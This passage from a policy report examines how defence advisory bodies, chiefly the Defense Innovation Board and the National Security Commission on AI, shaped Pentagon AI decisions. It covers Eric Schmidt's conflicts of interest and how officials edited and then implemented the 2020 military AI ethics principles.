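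Domhoff knew of only one detailed account of a defence committee at work. In it, Diana Roose (1975) used leaked minutes from a committee of industry executives that advised the Pentagon from 1962 to 1972. Domhoff concluded from her account that companies often care most about small points in the rules. An outsider looking for influence in strategy documents could miss it in the accounting and contract clauses.

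### Connected directors and contractors' profits

Two studies from the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, examine whether defence contractors profit from political connections. They mainly measure those connections by whether a company's directors used to hold government or military posts. Because neither study measures whether the company has a seat on an advisory committee, they provide only indirect evidence on this subject.

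*Political Connections of the Boards of Directors and Defense Contractors' Excessive Profits* (Wang, 2013) began with 96 listed companies among the Pentagon's 500 largest contractors in 2008. Wang searched the directors' biographies for words such as "senator", "admiral" and "ambassador", and found that 157 of 923 people had worked for the government or the armed forces. Wang then compared each company's return on assets (profit as a share of everything the company owns) in 2007, 2008 and 2009 with that of a firm of similar size in the same industry that was not a leading contractor. Across 276 company-years, return on assets was 4 percentage points higher than the matched firm's for contractors without such a director, and 1 point higher for those with at least one. The difference remained after controlling for size, industry concentration and whether the chief executive also chaired the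 board.

Wang took this as evidence against corruption and suggested that former officials help companies stay within the rules. But connected companies drew 21.6% of their revenue from defence contracts, compared with 8.5% for the others. Influence could bring companies more business without raising their profit margins, which a study of profit rates would not detect. The sample also includes food companies such as Kraft and Campbell Soup, whose profits depend on many things besides the Pentagon.

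Wang later supervised a master's thesis that repeated the analysis with more data. *Do Corporate Officers’ Political Connections affect Dod Contractor Profitability?* (Brewen, Couchman and Harvey, 2020) covered 330 company-years from 2009 to 2018. Contractors earned 0.9 percentage points more on their assets than similar companies, but political connections explained little of the difference. Only the share of directors with very senior backgrounds, such as former cabinet members and top generals, was related to profit, and that relation was marginal. The thesis also has a looser category of connection that includes service on a government advisory board, but it combines this with other connections, such as seats on the boards of national charities like the Boy Scouts, so the effect of advising can't be isolated.

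Brewen and colleagues put the excess profit at $11.4 billion, but this estimate is unreliable. They took a 0.9% return on companies' assets and applied it to all US discretionary spending in 2018, about half of which had nothing to do with defence.

### The arms companies that advised on a European defence fund

In 2015 the European Commission convened a Group of Personalities to advise on whether the EU should pay for defence research, which it had largely avoided. The members included the heads of Airbus, BAE Systems, Finmeccanica (now Leonardo), Indra, MBDA and Saab, along with politicians and the heads of research institutes. In February 2016 the group recommended spending at least €3.5 billion on this research between 2021 and 2027. The EU first ran two pilot programmes worth a combined €590 million, then set up a European Defence Fund with almost €8 billion for the same seven years.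 About a third of the fund was for research and the rest for developing equipment.

In *Fanning the Flames* (2022), the Transnational Institute and the European Network Against Arms Trade, which both campaign against the arms trade, traced €28.7 million from the pilot programmes to Leonardo, €22.8 million to Indra and €10.2 million to Airbus. Together, these three advisers' companies received about €62 million, or a tenth of the pilot money.

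These sums show that the advisers had a stake in the outcome, but they don't prove that the advice produced the fund. EU leaders had already endorsed a pilot for defence research in December 2013, more than a year before the group first met. Large arms companies would have won grants from almost any European defence programme, whoever had recommended it. The group may have influenced the scale and design of the spending, and it certainly gave the Commission a prominent endorsement for a plan it already had. The first test of influence is whether advice came before the decision. The group's advice came after EU leaders had accepted the principle of funding defence research, but before the budget was set.

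### The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb

The clearest American example of defence advisers urging restraint dates from 1949. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to launch an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee. Eight of its nine members met at the end of October, and all of them advised against the programme.

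In 1949, the General Advisory Committee to the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. But six members wrote that the United States should never build it, because its power had no limit and its use would mean slaughtering civilians. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed asking other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

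The commission sided with the committee, three to two. President Truman then consulted the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman, and on 31 January 1950 ordered work on the bomb to continue. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952.

President Truman rejected the General Advisory Committee's early advice against building the hydrogen bomb, although it came from some of the most qualified people in the country, who had no commercial interest in the decision. He also heard from the military chiefs and from physicists such as Edward Teller who wanted to build the bomb. The committee couldn't stop the work by refusing to help, because other scientists were willing to do it. The disagreement was largely about what the country should want, and being better informed gives an adviser no special advantage on that question. In 1954 the Atomic Energy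 Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had chaired the committee, after a hearing in which his opposition to the bomb was among the charges.

### What carries over to military AI

The drug studies suggest three cautions about judging a defence board's influence by how often officials follow its advice. A high rate of agreement needs a baseline, since a board that recommends what most officials already favour will look influential even if it changes nothing. The rate can also depend on when it is measured, because the FDA approved some drugs years after a negative vote. The rate also leaves out the questions that officials kept from the board, so those need to be considered alongside it.

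The FDA figures can't be applied to the Pentagon's main technology board. An FDA committee votes in public on one product after reviewing clinical trial data, and the agency then makes a dated decision. The Pentagon board is not allowed to advise on individual procurements, so there is usually no product on which to compare its advice with the department's decision. Its reports make recommendations without recording how many members agreed, and the decisions that follow may be classified or spread over several budgets. Officials can also accept a recommendation in part, or relabel existing work as a response to it, so there is no clear equivalent of an FDA approval or rejection.

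The two institutions also have different incentives. The FDA regulates companies and gains nothing from a drug's sales, while a defence ministry buys the product and uses it. When the FDA approves a drug that its committee voted against, patients and doctors can see the vote and complain. A defence secretary who sets aside a warning about an AI targeting system may face no such complaint, because the warning can be secret. The public could not read the 1949 report on the hydrogen bomb until the 1970s.

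A fair statistical test of advisory influence in defence would need dated recommendations, a record of what officials intended before receiving them, and the outcome of each. Some boards publish their recommendations, and budgets and directives show some of the outcomes, but what officials intended beforehand is hardest to establish.

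## Tracing advisers' recommendations into Pentagon decisions

The Defense Innovation Board advised the Pentagon from 2016 until officials merged it into another board in 2026. It numbered its early recommendations and voted in public, so outsiders can follow some of its advice from draft to decision. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, sent much of its advice to lawmakers, and the laws that followed are public. Eric Schmidt chaired both bodies, and his terms overlapped.

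### How the Defense Innovation Board worked

Defense Secretary Ash Carter set up the Defense Innovation Board to bring business leaders' ideas into the Pentagon. Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, led its 15 members. The board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020) list 12 members at a March 2020 meeting, including Kurt DelBene, an executive vice president at Microsoft; Marne Levine, who ran partnerships at Facebook; professors from Caltech, Duke and MIT; and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin suspended the Pentagon's advisory boards for a review in January 2021, and a year later he nominated Michael Bloomberg, founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, as the new chair. Members under Bloomberg included the technology investor Mary Meeker and Mac Thornberry, a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee.

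At the March 2020 meeting, subcommittee leaders presented three proposals, the other members discussed them, and Schmidt called a vote. All three passed unanimously. Congress had asked for one of them, and another concerned a digital recruiting post that Congress had devised. Schmidt complained that the recruiting plan was still "whittling around the edges of the bureaucracy", then supported it. After the votes, members of the public could speak for two minutes each, but the board could not reply.

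The public had even less opportunity to comment in January 2025. The official running that meeting said the public notice had gone up the same day and the board had received no written comments for lack of time, according to the transcript (Defense Innovation Board, 2025). Six members voted on two reports, but Will Roper recused himself from the vote on unmanned weapons, so the conflict-of-interest rules sometimes kept a member out of a decision.

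### The three recommendations Carter took up

The board presented 11 interim recommendations at its first meeting, in October 2016. Later that month Carter announced that he would adopt three of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carter to Create Chief Innovation Position*. He would create a chief innovation officer post, recruit computer scientists and software engineers, and invest more in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data.

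Carter's version of each proposal was smaller than the one the Defense Innovation Board described in its papers for January 2017. The board wanted a chief innovation officer with a substantial budget, preferably confirmed by the Senate, and warned that a mere adviser might have to "fight from the sidelines", but Carter chose an adviser. The board also proposed a separate military career track for computer scientists, to protect them from transfers to unrelated jobs, while Carter spoke of targeted recruitment. For machine learning, the board asked for a well-funded Pentagon centre, and Carter offered prize challenges modelled on a "virtual center of excellence". He left office less than three months after the announcement.

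The best candidate for a decision the board influenced is the Pentagon's later creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The board had proposed something similar, and the centre received staff and money. Schmidt told the March 2020 meeting that the centre hadn't come about just because a talented general decided on it, and pointed to "a great deal of preparatory work". He credited Joshua Marcuse, the board's executive director, with building political support inside the Pentagon and in Congress. But Schmidt was paying tribute to a departing colleague, and the Pentagon had its own reasons to organise its AI work, since it had already started Project Maven, its programme for finding objects and targets in imagery. The board probably helped the idea along, but the record doesn't show that the centre's creation depended on it.

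### What the Pentagon counted as implementation

Colleen Laughlin, the official who ran the 2020 meeting, said the Pentagon's progress updates covered actions "relevant to their recommendations", but her examples were loosely connected to the advice. For the board's 5G recommendations, she reported that the Pentagon had named four bases for testing. For its study of software buying, she cited a general's wish for faster acquisition, which "falls in line" with what the board had said.

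The most cited adoption figures come from a Pentagon news service story of 14 January 2025, *Defense Innovation Board Recommendations Continue to Advance National Security Efforts* (Lopez, 2025). Lopez wrote that the Pentagon had implemented nearly half of the 73 recommendations in four reports from 2023 and early 2024, and had "adopted for implementation" a third of the 65 in two reports from the summer of 2024. That is roughly 35 and 22 recommendations, or 57 of 138 (41%).

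The day before, Bloomberg told the board that the Pentagon had implemented 40% of its "initial recommendations" by the end of 2024. The two accounts agree only if Bloomberg counted recommendations that officials had accepted but perhaps not yet carried out. Members had heard the 40% figure in July 2024 as a forecast for the end of the year, according to the meeting transcript (Defense Innovation Board, 2024). The forecast's accuracy suggests that officials were working through a list they had already accepted. Lopez did not say which recommendations were on it.

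The board's timing also makes its influence hard to judge. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of unmanned systems, in August 2023, 17 months before the board's report on unmanned weapons. Thornberry, who presented the report, summed up its first recommendation as "buy a lot of something and just get going". If the Pentagon had then bought more drones, officials could have recorded the recommendation as adopted, even though they had already decided on the policy.

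The board's other report that day proposed ending some audits of fixed-price contracts under $2 million. It also suggested letting suppliers onto military networks without advance approval and holding them liable for any problems. Hegseth's AI strategy, signed a year later, also treated security approvals as obstacles. The similarity doesn't show that he took the idea from the board, because suppliers and many officials had wanted faster approvals for years.

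### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Members of Congress nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon two and the Department of Commerce one, according to WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021). Besides Schmidt, the commissioners from technology companies included Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle, Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's research director, and Andrew Moore, who led AI at Google's cloud business. Their companies were competing to sell cloud computing to the Pentagon. The vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary.

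In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission recommended raising federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. It also wanted the intelligence agencies to automate many tasks by 2030, according to VentureBeat, and called for a digital service academy to train civil servants. Schmidt had suggested a similar "Cyber Academy" at the Defense Innovation Board a year earlier.

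Much of the commission's influence came from writing its advice as draft legislation. Its staff wrote about a hundred pages, and Congress copied some sections word for word (Javers, 2022, *How Google's former CEO Eric Schmidt helped write A.I. laws in Washington*). Schmidt applied the same lesson to the White House. To get a policy out of its leaders, he said, "either they say it, or you write it for them". Lawmakers short of time and technical staff had a practical reason to use text that was ready to pass.

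The commission counted 19 of its recommendations in the defence law that Congress passed in December 2020. One made the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report directly to the deputy defence secretary, which gave the centre more influence in the Pentagon. The Pentagon later folded the centre into its Chief Digital and AI Office. In January 2026 it moved to bring that office more closely under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, according to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*. The commission's advice therefore changed who reported to whom, but only for about five years.

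Toh and Ayoub give a much higher count, with more than 100 recommendations becoming law in 2021. The figures may be compatible, since Congress passed another defence law that December and researchers can count a proposal with several parts more than once. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), a summary of the WIRED article in the AI newsletter The Batch, says the recommendations appear in "over 190 laws", but WIRED gives no such number and the summary later gives the figure as 19. The count of 19 is the firmest because it refers to one law. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247* shows that Congress later required the Pentagon to report on the commission's recommendations and the funding for each related activity. Such reports are a better guide than these counts to whether money followed the advice.

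Some of the lawmakers who adopted the advice had also asked for it. Representatives Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik led the effort to create the commission and then worked to put its recommendations into defence bills, according to MeriTalk. Thornberry appointed Schmidt to the commission while chairing the House Armed Services Committee, and the law containing the 19 recommendations is named after him. Congress had asked the commission how to strengthen America's position in AI, so it is not surprising that lawmakers welcomed advice to spend more. The commission clearly influenced the wording of the law, and probably how quickly it passed, but there is less evidence that it changed the direction lawmakers wanted to take.

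The commission favoured developing fully autonomous weapons, provided that commanders authorised their use and followed international law, according to The Batch. This position requires a human to decide to use the weapon but not necessarily to approve each target, so it allows more than the limit on autonomous weapons that Anthropic later sought. Congress and the Pentagon could accept the commission's condition without giving up any type of weapon.

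### Sorting the adopted advice

Only some of the recommendations that officials adopted are identified in the public record. The table separates advice that limits how the military uses AI from advice that speeds up buying or builds the staff and systems AI depends on.

| Adopted advice | Total | Speeds up or builds capacity | Restrains | Unclear or not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter's decisions, October 2016 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
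| Progress update to the board, March 2020 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Six board reports, 2023–24 | about 57 | – | – | about 57 |
| AI commission, December 2020 law | 19 | 5 | 0 | 14 |

Of the 14 named items, 12 speed up adoption or build capacity, one restrains adoption, and one is unclear. The restraint is the set of AI ethics principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 on the board's advice. The unclear item is a group working on "zero trust" security, which requires networks to keep checking users and devices even after they are inside. This can delay a new system or make it safe enough to connect.

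The 14 are not a random sample, because officials chose what to report to the board in 2020 and the press picked out examples from the 2020 law. The six later reports might contain some restraint, but probably not much, since they covered science strategy, investment, barriers to innovation, data, cooperation with allies and incentives to adopt technology faster. Some of the advice is also secret. Schmidt said a separate team had a similar effect on the classified parts of national security bills, a claim outsiders cannot check.

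The imbalance began with the advice. Of the Defense Innovation Board's first 12 recommendations, only the fourth was mainly a check on weapons, calling for regular cybersecurity reviews of the weapons' software and the removal of any weaknesses found. The eighth would give the Pentagon the source code of systems built for it, which could help with testing or with making changes faster. The other ten concerned people, money, data, computing and simpler procedures.

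The AI commission did propose some checks. Horvitz led its work on trustworthy and ethical AI, and by late 2021 Congress was considering two of its proposals. One would have given each armed service a full-time senior leader for responsible AI. The other would have required formal reviews of the risks to privacy and civil liberties when an AI system involves people in the US. Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, supported some of these ideas but told WIRED that the commission mostly wanted to deploy AI, not constrain it. The December 2020 law also told the Pentagon to make sure that suppliers developed the AI it bought ethically and responsibly, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*. That requirement is a restraint on paper, but the commission did not necessarily propose it.

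### Why adoption rates overstate influence

An adoption rate can look high because officials chose both the advisers and the questions. Austin set the eight topics that Bloomberg's board studied. The Science, Technology, and Innovation Board, the merged board that replaced it in 2026, publishes more detail about how its members are chosen. Under its membership plan, Michael's office asks the board's staff and senior Pentagon officials for names, and the official who manages the board shortens the list. Michael then reviews it with the defence secretary's White House liaison. The secretary or deputy secretary can later change the membership to suit the work assigned.

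Some advice requires little persuasion because its recipients know the adviser's views and share them. Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 after employees protested. Schmidt later told senators that he had disagreed with the decision, which he called an "aberration" in the technology industry, according to O'Brien. Lawmakers who wanted more cooperation between the Pentagon and technology companies could expect the commission he led to recommend it. The commissioners then supplied detail, public standing and bill text for a policy its sponsors already favoured.

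The rates also count every recommendation equally, so a proposal to train staff in contracting matters as much as one to reorganise the Pentagon's budget. Officials tend to accept the easier proposals first. Jennifer Pahlka, a board member and founder of the civic technology group Code for America, warned the 2020 meeting that the board's work could easily end up as change at the margins. An adoption rate of 40% can therefore include many small changes and leave out the ones the advisers considered most important.

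### Schmidt's investments and the case for advisers with ties

Javers found that Schmidt and organisations connected to him made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the AI commission. One of the first was in Beacon, a logistics start-up, five months after his appointment. Javers found no sign that Schmidt broke any rule. People close to Schmidt said he had disclosed the investments to the government, but the filing was confidential and the commission's public biography of him did not mention them.

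On 13 December 2022, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Austin about these and earlier reports. Warren (2022) pointed out that Schmidt's venture capital firm had invested in Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force had selected for contracts worth up to $950 million, and in Duality Technologies, which won Pentagon research contracts while Schmidt chaired the commission. Google had also won a $17 million Pentagon subcontract for image recognition a year after Schmidt joined the Defense Innovation Board. Warren asked Austin ten questions, including whether Schmidt had received any ethics waivers and whether the Pentagon had asked any board members to sell investments or step aside.

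Warren's letter shows that Schmidt had unusual access to the Pentagon and stood to gain from the policies he recommended, but not that he steered a contract to any company. The $950 million was a ceiling, so we can't tell from it how much Rebellion Defense received. But advice to spend billions more on AI could raise the value of dozens of his investments, even if he steered no contracts.

The law Warren cited bars special government employees such as Schmidt from taking part in a "particular matter" that affects their finances. That wording fits a contract award better than a national spending plan. This may help explain why Walter Shaub, a former head of the US Office of Government Ethics, told Javers that the arrangement was a conflict of interest but "technically legal".

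Defenders of such appointments argue that the government needs people who know the industry, and that those people usually have money or jobs in it. The Pentagon made a similar argument in 2023, when Warren questioned ties to investors at its Office of Strategic Capital, which encourages private investment in military technology. Heidi Shyu, then under secretary for research and engineering, replied that private capital was the main source of funding for new technology and that the Pentagon could gain lasting advantages by working with it, according to Task & Purpose. Ylli Bajraktari, who ran the AI commission's staff, defended the commission by saying that most of its members did not come from technology companies.

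This argument is a persuasive reason to let industry executives give advice, but a weaker reason to put one of them in charge, and it does not justify keeping their investments secret. Shaub agreed that experts were extremely important, but said Schmidt could have published his investments or stopped investing in AI while he was chair. The government would still have had his knowledge if he had done either. Some of the expertise was also available from people outside the companies, such as the professors on the Defense Innovation Board, though academics can have financial interests too.

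Enforcing even the existing disclosure rules took a lawsuit. The commission held all its meetings in private for its first year, until the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued, according to the group. The case forced the commission to release many documents, including members' ethics forms, but with the details blacked out.

In October 2021, four days after the commission closed, Schmidt announced a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which he funded himself. Bajraktari ran it, more than a dozen of the commission's staff joined, and Work and Thornberry became advisers. As a private body, it could keep advising the government without following the rules for federal advisory committees.

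### Advisers in uniform and the merged board

In June 2025, the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives into a new unit, Detachment 201: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew of Thinking Machines Lab. Because it is a military unit, the rules for federal advisory committees do not apply to it, and outsiders cannot calculate what share of its recommendations the Army adopts. Its members may still have more influence than members of an advisory board, because they work inside the Army and can advise soldiers directly. Evidence of that influence would have to come from changes in Army plans and training after June 2025 that officials traced to the four officers.

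Officials said the merged Science, Technology, and Innovation Board would replace its predecessors' competing recommendations with a single, faster source of advice. Milan Nikolich chairs the board, whose members include former acting defence secretary Christopher Miller, former deputy secretary David Norquist, Victoria Coleman and Steven Walker, who both directed the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia. The Department of War's announcement gives retired military ranks for eight members but no one's employer, so readers have to look up each person's business interests.

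The Science, Technology and Innovation Board received its first tasks on 30 January 2026, three weeks after Hegseth signed his AI strategy. Congress required two of them, a study of a missile test site in the Pacific and another on how the Pentagon should organise software delivery, according to the board's *Current Efforts*. Two permanent subcommittees have broader briefs. One looks at strategic options, including norms of behaviour and the thresholds at which conflicts escalate, and the other at new technology and commercial practice. No task description mentions limits on military AI. The board's website lists generative AI among recent study topics, but its predecessors appear to have done that work.

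## The Pentagon's AI principles, from advice to audit

Of the recommendations that the Pentagon is publicly known to have adopted, only the AI ethics principles of February 2020 are a clear restraint. They are also unusually well documented. The Defense Innovation Board published its wording, the Pentagon published its own four months later, and two government watchdogs have since examined what officials did next.

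### Why officials wanted principles

Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked the board for the principles in 2018, after Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven. According to Klare's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (2019), Pentagon leaders needed Silicon Valley's engineers to build AI weapons and feared more protests. Joshua Marcuse, the board's executive director, gave a similar reason publicly. In Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War*, he predicted that a show of caution and rigorous testing would ease many of the worries the Pentagon had heard from companies it worked with or hoped to work with. The request, he added, had come from inside the Pentagon, particularly from its chief information officer, Dana Deasy.

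The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy had already promised a set of principles and made leadership in military ethics one of its five pillars. The board therefore did not have to argue that the Pentagon needed principles, and could influence only their content. Officials wanted the principles partly to gain legitimacy, which gave the board some leverage, because the engineers whom officials hoped to win over would notice an empty promise.

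### Fifteen months of consultation

The Defense Innovation Board held two public listening sessions at universities and three expert roundtables, and collected almost 200 pages of public comments. More than 100 people contributed, including leading AI researchers, retired four-star generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists, according to the board's *AI Principles*. Members also tested their draft in a classified session and a tabletop exercise, using current intelligence about how armies might apply AI. They had planned to publish in June 2019 but finished on 31 October.

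Pentagon officials were involved throughout. They formed a working group, which included officials from allied governments, to help the board gather information. This probably made the advice more practical, but it also let officials see the text take shape. Their later acceptance is therefore weaker evidence of the board's influence than if the advice had surprised them.

The Arms Control Association, the US research and advocacy group that published Klare's report, asked for human control over all weapons and for autonomous systems to shut down automatically if they lost contact with their operators. The board included neither demand in the principles. It asked for "appropriate levels of judgment", and Breaking Defense pointed out that a weapon choosing its own targets could conceivably meet that standard, as long as people were accountable for the results.

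The board wrote that it had designed the principles "neither to gloss over contentious issues nor restrict the Department's capabilities". It advised on how to build and use military AI and left others to decide which uses to give up.

### What the Pentagon changed

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles on 24 February 2020. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* credits the board's recommendations and thanks its members, but doesn't mention that officials had edited all five principles.

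| Principle | The board, October 2019 | The Pentagon, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" use judgment and remain responsible for "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | "DoD personnel" use "judgment and care" and remain responsible for "development, deployment, and use" |
| Equitable | Steps to "avoid" unintended bias that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons" | Steps to "minimize" unintended bias |
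| Traceable | An engineering discipline advanced enough for "technical experts" to understand the systems | Systems developed and deployed so that "relevant personnel" understand them |
| Reliable | Testing for "safety, security, and robustness" within a defined "domain of use" | Testing for "safety, security, and effectiveness" within "defined uses" |
| Governable | Ability to avoid "unintended harm or disruption", and "human or automated" shutdown of systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Ability to avoid "unintended consequences" and to shut down systems that show "unintended behavior" |

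Some of the Pentagon's edits made the text firmer. It changed the board's "should" to "will", and its version of "traceable" is arguably stronger too. The board described a goal for the engineering profession, while the Pentagon's wording applies to each system, and "relevant personnel" can include the operator as well as the engineer.

The Pentagon's most serious change was dropping the word "outcomes". Under the board's wording, somebody would have to answer for what a system did, even if everyone had followed procedure. Michael McQuade, a board member and vice president for research at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters, "You definitely can't say 'the machine screwed up, oh well.'" The Pentagon's version makes people responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, and requires them to take care. Under that wording, an official whose system killed the wrong people could argue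 that everyone had taken care and that nobody could have foreseen the result. The term "DoD personnel" also seems to exclude suppliers' engineers, although *Ethics for an Automated Army*, an article about military AI guidelines, describes the principles as covering contractors.

In the "equitable" principle, the word "minimize" allows for some remaining bias, which is realistic for systems that learn from imperfect data. By dropping "harm to persons", the Pentagon extended the principle to all bias, even bias that only wastes money, but it also removed the reminder of why bias matters in war. A targeting system that learned from poor data might mistake civilians for fighters. The Pentagon also dropped "robustness" from the "reliable" principle. The word usually refers to how well a system copes with conditions its designers did not expect, including an enemy's attempts to fool it. An effective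 system may work well in the conditions its designers planned for and still fail in others.

The clause on shutting systems down went through three versions. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* printed a draft on 31 October that referred to the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems showing unintended escalatory or other behaviour. At the public meeting that day, members changed this to "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". Milo Medin, a Google vice president and board member, said that Danny Hillis, a computer scientist on the board, had felt strongly that the word "human" should appear. Medin thought the draft already allowed a person to switch a system off, and wanted to preserve automatic shutdown, which could be as simple as a hardware cut-out. McQuade said the clause took no position on who or what should control the switch.

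The Pentagon then removed "human or automated", which returned the clause almost to the draft that the members had amended, and also removed "escalatory". Read literally, the clause lost little, since unintended behaviour includes unintended escalation and the ability to deactivate a system can be human or automatic. But Klare reported that arms control experts cared about this principle in particular because it affected commanders' ability to prevent escalation in a crisis, above all a nuclear one. The board's text would have given test officials a written reason to check for the risk of escalation.

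Critics objected to wording that remained after the edits. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) called the proposals hazy and the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care" open to numerous interpretations. It is hard to show that someone has breached a requirement to be "appropriate". The principles that require something checkable, such as auditable documentation or testing throughout a system's life, are easier to enforce.

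### What Directive 3000.09 already required

The Pentagon had rules on autonomous weapons before it had principles on AI. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials can approve a weapon that attacks without a person choosing each target. Defense One overstated the directive when it described it as giving a human a veto over any action an autonomous system might take in combat.

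Much of what the board proposed was already policy for weapons. The 2012 directive required realistic testing and required developers to limit failures that could cause unintended attacks. Weapons that could not complete an attack as planned had to break it off or ask an operator for instructions. People who authorised or operated the weapons had to use "appropriate care". The board's phrase "appropriate levels of judgment" echoed the directive, and the Pentagon brought the text closer to it by adding "care". Officials also removed the board's word "outcomes", which had gone beyond the directive.

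The 2012 directive had no counterpart to the principle on bias. It asked for controls that trained operators could understand, while the "traceable" principle also covers data sources and design documents. The largest addition was scope, since the principles also apply to Project Maven and to AI for maintenance, staffing and intelligence. The board noted that the directive does not deal with AI as such, or with AI outside weapons. Maven, the programme that prompted the principles, was largely outside the directive because its software picks out objects for human analysts and is not an autonomous weapon.

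In January 2023 the Pentagon revised the directive to require that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be consistent with the ethical principles. This is the best evidence that the advisers changed the text of a rule, since a directive has more force inside the Pentagon than a statement of principles. But the requirement covers only weapons, and the revision kept "appropriate levels of human judgment" as its main standard. People still disagree about which weapons the rule covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating as the Pentagon puts more AI into weapons.

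### From principles to a toolkit

The Pentagon sought money for AI itself right away. Its next budget request included $800 million for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and Project Maven, according to *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* (Klare, 2020). The centre was also supposed to coordinate work on the principles.

Work on applying the principles took shape more slowly. In May 2021 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, reaffirmed them in a memo, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*, and set six priority areas, or "tenets", for putting them into practice. A Responsible AI Working Council began meeting that month to coordinate the military's branches. In June 2022 the Pentagon published the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which divided the job into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office.

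The strategy produced a Responsible AI Toolkit, which helps project teams check their systems against the principles and record problems. The Chief Digital and AI Office describes the toolkit as a "voluntary process", so a team under pressure to deliver can skip it.

Officials saw all this mainly as a way to speed up the use of AI. The 2022 strategy holds that responsible AI speeds adoption by building trust and overcoming hesitancy, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Staff of the Chief Digital and AI Office told the auditors that their Responsible AI Division's job was "accelerating AI adoption by building trust" through testing and monitoring, and streamlining policy barriers. Testing that earns an operator's trust is useful, and the division could still stop a bad system, but each time it did so it would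 be working against its own goal of faster adoption.

### What happened to the twelve recommendations

The board had attached twelve recommendations to the principles and, for most of them, named the office responsible. The recommendations are a better test of influence than the principles because the board used them to request committees, staff, research and tests.

| The board's recommendation | What followed | Position in late 2026 |
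|---|---|---|
| 1. Make the principles official policy | Memos in 2020 and 2021; Directive 3000.09 in 2023 | Done |
| 2. Create a senior steering committee under the deputy secretary | A working-level council without a charter | Partly done |
| 3. Develop AI engineering as a discipline | – | Unclear |
| 4. Train staff at every level | Pentagon still unable to identify its whole AI workforce in 2023 | Unfinished |
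| 5. Study AI's effects on deterrence and escalation | – | Unclear |
| 6. Fund research on reproducible AI results | – | Unclear |
| 7. Set benchmarks for reliability | An order in 2026 for benchmarks of "model objectivity" | Different aim |
| 8. Strengthen testing of AI | Deep cuts to a related testing office in 2025 | Set back |
| 9. Sort AI uses by risk | A voluntary toolkit | Partly done |
| 10. Check that the principles are applied | 35 of 64 lines of effort complete by April 2026 | Unfinished |
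| 11. Start a university research project on AI safety | – | Unclear |
| 12. Hold a yearly conference on AI safety | – | Unclear |

Officials clearly carried out only one of the board's recommendations, which asked for documents. When the board wanted a new check on projects, officials usually chose something weaker. For example, the board's proposed steering committee would have reported to the second most senior person in the Pentagon and made sure that AI projects matched the principles. Officials instead created a council that was a forum for staff.

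The five "unclear" entries mostly concern research. The Pentagon funds AI research through many offices, so a project on reproducibility, for example, can't be credited to the board unless a document connects the two.

The board also gave four of the twelve tasks to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon abolished in 2022. Its successor, the Chief Digital and AI Office, inherited the work and at first had a stronger position, reporting directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 officials placed the office under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the centre, said the move signalled to the force that AI "isn't a priority", while supporters said it would bring AI research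 and deployment closer together. Both views are about how quickly the Pentagon can adopt AI, but the move also put the office responsible for the principles one level further from the top.

### The Inspector General's evaluation in 2024

The Pentagon's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reported on the Chief Digital and AI Office on 14 November 2024. The evaluators had planned to examine the office's policies and how it bought and developed AI, but they dropped the second part because so much of the policy was unfinished. They interviewed officials in four offices and reviewed drafts, memos and meeting records.

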